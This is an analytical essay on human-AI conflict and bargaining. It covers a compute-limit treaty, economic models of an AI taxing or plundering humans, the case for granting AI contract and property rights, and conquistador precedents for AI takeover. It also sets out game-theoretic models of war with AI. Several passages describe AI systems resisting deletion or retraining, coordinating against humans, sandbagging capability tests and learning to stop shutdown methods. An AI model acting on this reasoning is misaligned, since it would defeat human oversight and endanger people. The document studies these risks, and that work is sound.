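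The draft treaty is less exposed than those plans, because its limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. It also has a stricter limit for further training, so developers could not make up for a smaller model with unlimited reinforcement learning. But improvements in algorithms would use up that margin. If they reduce the computing needed for a given model by a factor of k each year, the margin lasts for

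years = ln(100) / ln(k)

The margin would last 6.6 years at k = 2 and 4.2 years at k = 3. It would last the twenty years an enhanced child needs to grow up only if efficiency improved by no more than about 26 per cent a year. Anthropic trained some of its leading models with much less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the true margin may already be smaller.

The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but only if it knew about the improvements, and secret projects would have no reason to report them. A halt long enough for enhancement would therefore depend heavily on the research ban, which would be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to enforce.

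Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use large amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. This would help the treaty somewhat, because if inspectors controlled nearly all the large groups of chips, researchers working in secret would have trouble testing their ideas at scale.

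## Rivalry among AI systems and what humans could bargain with

If enhancement came too late and no treaty held, humans would have to deal with a stronger AI, as Siam did with Britain and France. Siam survived as a buffer between the two rivals and found something to offer each. A few economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked, mostly with simple models, whether humans could do the same. The models show what peace would depend on, but nobody can yet test them on a real superintelligence.

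### When an AI would rather tax than steal

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it will buy or steal the zinc, whichever costs less. If governments can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc.

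Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. Humans can move their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI steals everything, it gains S now, but humans leave and it gains only s in each later period. If it skims a smaller amount, T, they stay. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the AI puts on a gain next period compared with the same gain now. Skimming pays if

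T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose stealing everything brings 100 once, skimming brings 40 each period, and the AI can still get 10 each period after humans leave. The AI skims if its discount factor δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

Humans may have no rival AI to turn to, because one AI dominates or the AIs agree not to compete. Even then, stealing everything has a drawback for the AI, since people who expect to lose everything produce less. The same formula applies, with s now meaning what the AI can take from people who have stopped making an effort. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in his subjects' output will tax them instead of plundering them.

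Finally, Thompson considers an AI with only one chance to take from humans, and so no stake in their future output. Humans can respond by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. The model comes from a study of how people in west central Africa traded with bandits. If trade is worth E to the AI, ignoring humans is worth I, and β measures how much the AI discounts a short delay, it pays in advance when

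β ≥ I/E

| Setting | If the AI is patient | If the AI is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can flee to a rival | It skims, and humans stay | It takes everything once, and humans then lose less under a rival |
| One AI, with no way out | It taxes | It takes everything it can in every period |
| An AI with no lasting stake | It pays in advance | It leaves humans at subsistence |

Thompson says human welfare falls from each setting to the next because humans lose first the power to punish, then the chance to leave, and then the AI's interest in their future. The payoffs only partly support this. A patient AI takes an amount with the same label whether or not humans can leave, so leaving helps only against an impatient one. Trade on credit gives humans their best payoff, the same as they get when governments can punish theft. But from each setting to the next, humans can do less if the AI treats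 them badly. In the last setting they can only refuse to work, which keeps them poor.

Thompson thinks the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that humans can't punish or escape. He expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it doesn't age and can keep backups. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would have good reason to hurry. A patient AI would have more reason than an impatient one to invest in machines that could do the miners' work.

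If such machines let the AI get 38 a period without human help instead of 10, the formula implies that it would skim only if δ were at least 0.97. At 40, it wouldn't skim however patient it was. The zinc example also leaves out a simpler kind of theft. Although an AI can't seize next year's zinc today, it can seize the mine that will produce it.

Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, and expects it to feed and educate them and give them medical care if that raised their output. Humans could therefore avoid the model's worst outcome and still be much worse off than Siam ever was under its treaties.

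### Contracts instead of attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start with AI of roughly human ability, so that neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Under present law an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has reason to delete or retrain it, and the AI has reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein give the choices these payoffs:

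| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to fight would not solve it, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

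Giving AI a right not to be deleted might not help either. In the model, the AI obeys only if obeying brings it more than 1,000, and humans keep exploiting an obedient AI only if they get more than 3,000. They can divide 5,000 to satisfy both conditions. But if the value of a successful attack is changed to 3,999, no division works. Humans would also give something up by respecting such a right, so AIs would doubt that humans would keep doing so.

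Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. Each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and neither gains by cheating because courts enforce the contracts. An attack still brings 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than an attack would bring.

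They leave out discounting and say it would only increase the number of exchanges needed, which is too optimistic. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If trade had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending after each exchange, it would be worth 3,000 on average, less than an attack would be worth. The numbers are only illustrative, and billions of contracts could add up quickly, but peace still depends on both sides expecting trade to last.

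Contract rights also leave some danger of war, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. Let V be the total value of trade to each side, and q the chance that the other side attacks at the start. Trading is the better choice only if

q < (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000)

If V is 10,000, a side should trade unless it thinks the chance of attack is above 83 per cent. The limit falls to 50 per cent if V is 6,000, and to only 9 per cent if V is 5,100. So when trade is worth barely more than conquest, a little suspicion is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early, while they could still refuse, because giving up something voluntarily would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

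Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the treaty powers traded with the countries they coerced, and used force partly to get better terms. Trade seems to protect the weaker side only when the stronger side can't get better terms by threatening it.

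### What humans could sell

An AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein explain this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers.

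The lawyer is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so something else would have to limit it. If it were short of computer chips, it could save them for some of its work and hire people, who don't need AI chips to live, to do the rest. It could pay them with things it could easily make, such as new medicines. If it were short of energy, people would compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

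The theory does not guarantee that humans would earn enough to live on, either. A superintelligence might have a use for human labour but value it less than the land needed to grow the workers' food. The accountant does not face this problem, because the lawyer has no use for the food she lives on.

Salib and Goldstein think cooperation could survive until AI faced almost no risk in a war and had almost nothing to gain from trade. They don't assume that every superintelligent AI would be that strong, but they say granting or refusing rights would make no difference against one that was.

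### Sharing a property system

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to own property and refuse work. His argument doesn't depend on human labour, since humans could live on income from land and shares. He argues that AIs would leave this property alone because stealing it would damage a system of property rights they also relied on.

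Assadi points out that the other 49 American states could change the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars. One reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories in Russia after 1917.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, whereas AIs would do useful work and humans would not, so AIs could agree to rob only those who produced nothing. Assadi replied that AI progress would eventually make today's AIs useless too, so the weaker ones would see such a rule as a threat to their own savings. Even the strongest might hold back, since the others could strike or demand higher pay. Filan suggested that the strongest AIs could instead take over the weaker ones' computers and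 run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first.

This defence works only if AIs expect to become obsolete. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade themselves to avoid obsolescence if AIs could. Filan answered that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, but nobody designed the human brain that way. Human enhancement has progressed slowly so far, which supports Filan. AIs might keep up through upgrades while humans fell behind, and then AIs would have no reason to fear sharing the humans' fate.

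Colonial history also counts against Assadi's argument. European powers took land across Africa and Asia without making property in London or Paris less secure. Western jurists did not count the colonised societies as civilised, so a French investor had no reason to think his own property would be taken next. AIs could draw a similar line between themselves and humans. Assadi's argument is stronger if AIs differ so much from each other that they can't agree where to draw it.

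### Whether AI systems would work together

Rivalry among AIs would not help humans if the AIs formed a common front. Identical copies of one system could have identical goals, and Salib and Goldstein think the copies might act as a single player. Filan added that AIs could examine records of each other's training to find out whether they thought alike. Human diplomats can't do this, yet the treaty powers still stayed fairly united over their courts for decades.

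AIs might not form a common front against humans, though. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob could overpower him, but will fail if its members can't coordinate. Each AI might similarly prefer that others took the risk of attacking humans. Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to agree. He also suggests giving them legal rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries rather than with a government of AIs.

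Salib and Goldstein would make it harder for AIs to coordinate by denying them the right to copy themselves without oversight. They would also oppose giving AIs full privacy. An AI might have to record how it used its computing power and share a copy of itself with regulators. Humans would have to set these rules while they could still enforce them, because a superintelligence could probably evade any it disliked.

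AIs might not compete for humans even if they could not cooperate with each other. In Thompson's model, a rival welcomes people who flee to it and takes less from them than the AI they left. A real rival might want the humans' mines and power stations but not the humans themselves. Britain and France wanted Siam as a buffer because it lay between their colonies, and humans may have no such advantage.

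### How the conquistadors exploited local rivalries

The stronger side can also exploit divisions among the weak. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post for the research group AI Impacts, describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and found allies among people who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

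Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He took the emperor hostage and later allied with some of the Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He also relied on local allies, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

The conquistadors were also divided. Cortés had gone to Mexico illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought each other. But no local ruler managed to win by playing the Spaniards off against one another. Kokotajlo attributes this to the invaders' better technology and greater experience of this kind of conquest, and says they were probably "united in the ways that mattered".

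Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. Disease still plausibly explains part of the success in Mexico and Peru, though in Mexico smallpox killed people on all sides. Afonso's conquests are better evidence for Kokotajlo because they involved neither plague nor civil war, but Afonso wanted only ports, not whole empires. We also can't tell from three striking successes how often such attempts fail. Kokotajlo replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he had not left out many failures.

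Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, treats these cases as suggestive, not as proof. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that become the real rulers. A government that used a powerful AI to defeat its rivals could end up like Cortés's allies. The danger is greatest if each group of humans fears the others more than it fears the AI.

### War as a test of strength

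Battlefield proof can matter because it tells both sides what they could expect from another war. Goldstein explains this with a standard model of bargaining. Two sides want shares of the same resources, which add up to 1. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace if A's share is between

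p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, both sides would do better than war under any split that gives A between 40% and 60%. The width of this range always equals d, the fraction of resources war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose an AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance and humans think they have 60 per cent. The AI will demand at least 0.64 of what is at stake and humans at least 0.48. These demands add up to 1.12, which is more than there is to divide, so no deal can satisfy both. Neither side can resolve the disagreement by telling the other how strong it is, because both have reason to exaggerate.

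A war can end this disagreement by giving both sides the same evidence. Japan's war with China gave such evidence to the many observers who had expected China to win, and the battle of the Sakarya gave it to France.

Humans and AIs would probably find it hard to agree on each side's chances of winning a war. Goldstein notes that test scores don't translate into odds of winning, and that there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to compare with. People who think of AI as a tool may not take it seriously as an opponent.

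Fighting to find out would be extremely dangerous. Human enemies often limit their wars by sparing cities or civilians, because each side has its own to protect. AIs might have no civilians to protect, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein's analysis covers only AI of roughly human ability. He compares a conflict with a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill. Such a conflict would leave humans no chance to negotiate afterwards using what they had learned.

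Peaceful evidence can sometimes show how strong a side is. Before Japan had fought China, for example, Bertie judged it too strong to coerce. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, war games, and AIs that analyse evidence in ways similar to humans. But an AI might deliberately do badly in a test, and if humans demonstrated a method of shutting it down, it might learn how to stop them.

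Humans might not need to show that they could win a war against AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. Losing those chips would hurt the AI far more than it hurt people. An AI could inspect such a system without going to war. The threat would be credible unless the AI could disable the system or make chips some other way, and a superintelligence might be able to do both.

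### Why catching up could provoke an attack

Proof that the weaker side is gaining strength can also frighten the stronger side into attacking early. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side gaining strength can't bind itself to keep the terms later.

Suppose an AI would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now, and war would destroy a tenth of the resources. There are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and whoever wins now keeps both. By attacking, the AI can expect

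0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62

Now suppose that humans will have an even chance of winning a war by the second period. They could then expect 0.45 from fighting and would refuse less, leaving the AI at most 0.55. Even if they gave the AI everything in the first period, it would get only 1.55 in total, so it attacks.

Both sides would prefer a deal in which humans gave up the first period's resources and took only 0.3 in the second. The AI would get the other 1.7, and humans would do better than the 0.18 they could expect from a war now. But humans would have good reason to demand more once they were strong enough, and the AI knows this.

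A smaller shift is less dangerous. If humans could reach only a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, they would insist on 0.27 in the second period. The AI could then get up to 1.73 over the two periods without fighting, which is more than it would expect to get from war. Goldstein cites research suggesting that states can often settle gradual changes in power by bargaining, whereas sudden changes are more likely to lead to war.

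Goldstein worries mainly about the opposite case, in which humans attack first because AI is growing stronger, or AI attacks first because it expects them to. He cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attack meant to prevent such a shift in power. Japan may have gone to war in 1894 for a similar reason, because Russia was growing stronger. A rising state can also face a coalition, as Japan did in 1895.

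Some bargains would change the balance of power between humans and AI. If an AI accepted an off switch, humans would have more power over it in every later negotiation. If humans let an AI improve itself, it would gain power over them. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue, because even a limited concession shifts some power.

Human enhancement would be especially easy to anticipate, so an AI that feared more capable humans could act while the first enhanced children were still growing up. Salib and Goldstein want humans to become more capable alongside AI, so that AI would still have something to lose in a war and gain from trade. This would be safest if it kept the balance between them roughly steady. Catching up would mean closing the gap quickly, which would be riskier.

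Britain did not attack Japan as Japan grew stronger, and giving Japan what it wanted did Britain little harm. Goldstein likewise notes that a power shift is less dangerous if the rising side is content with the existing arrangement. Humans would have to convince a superintelligent AI that they wanted only limited things and would not want more once they could take it.
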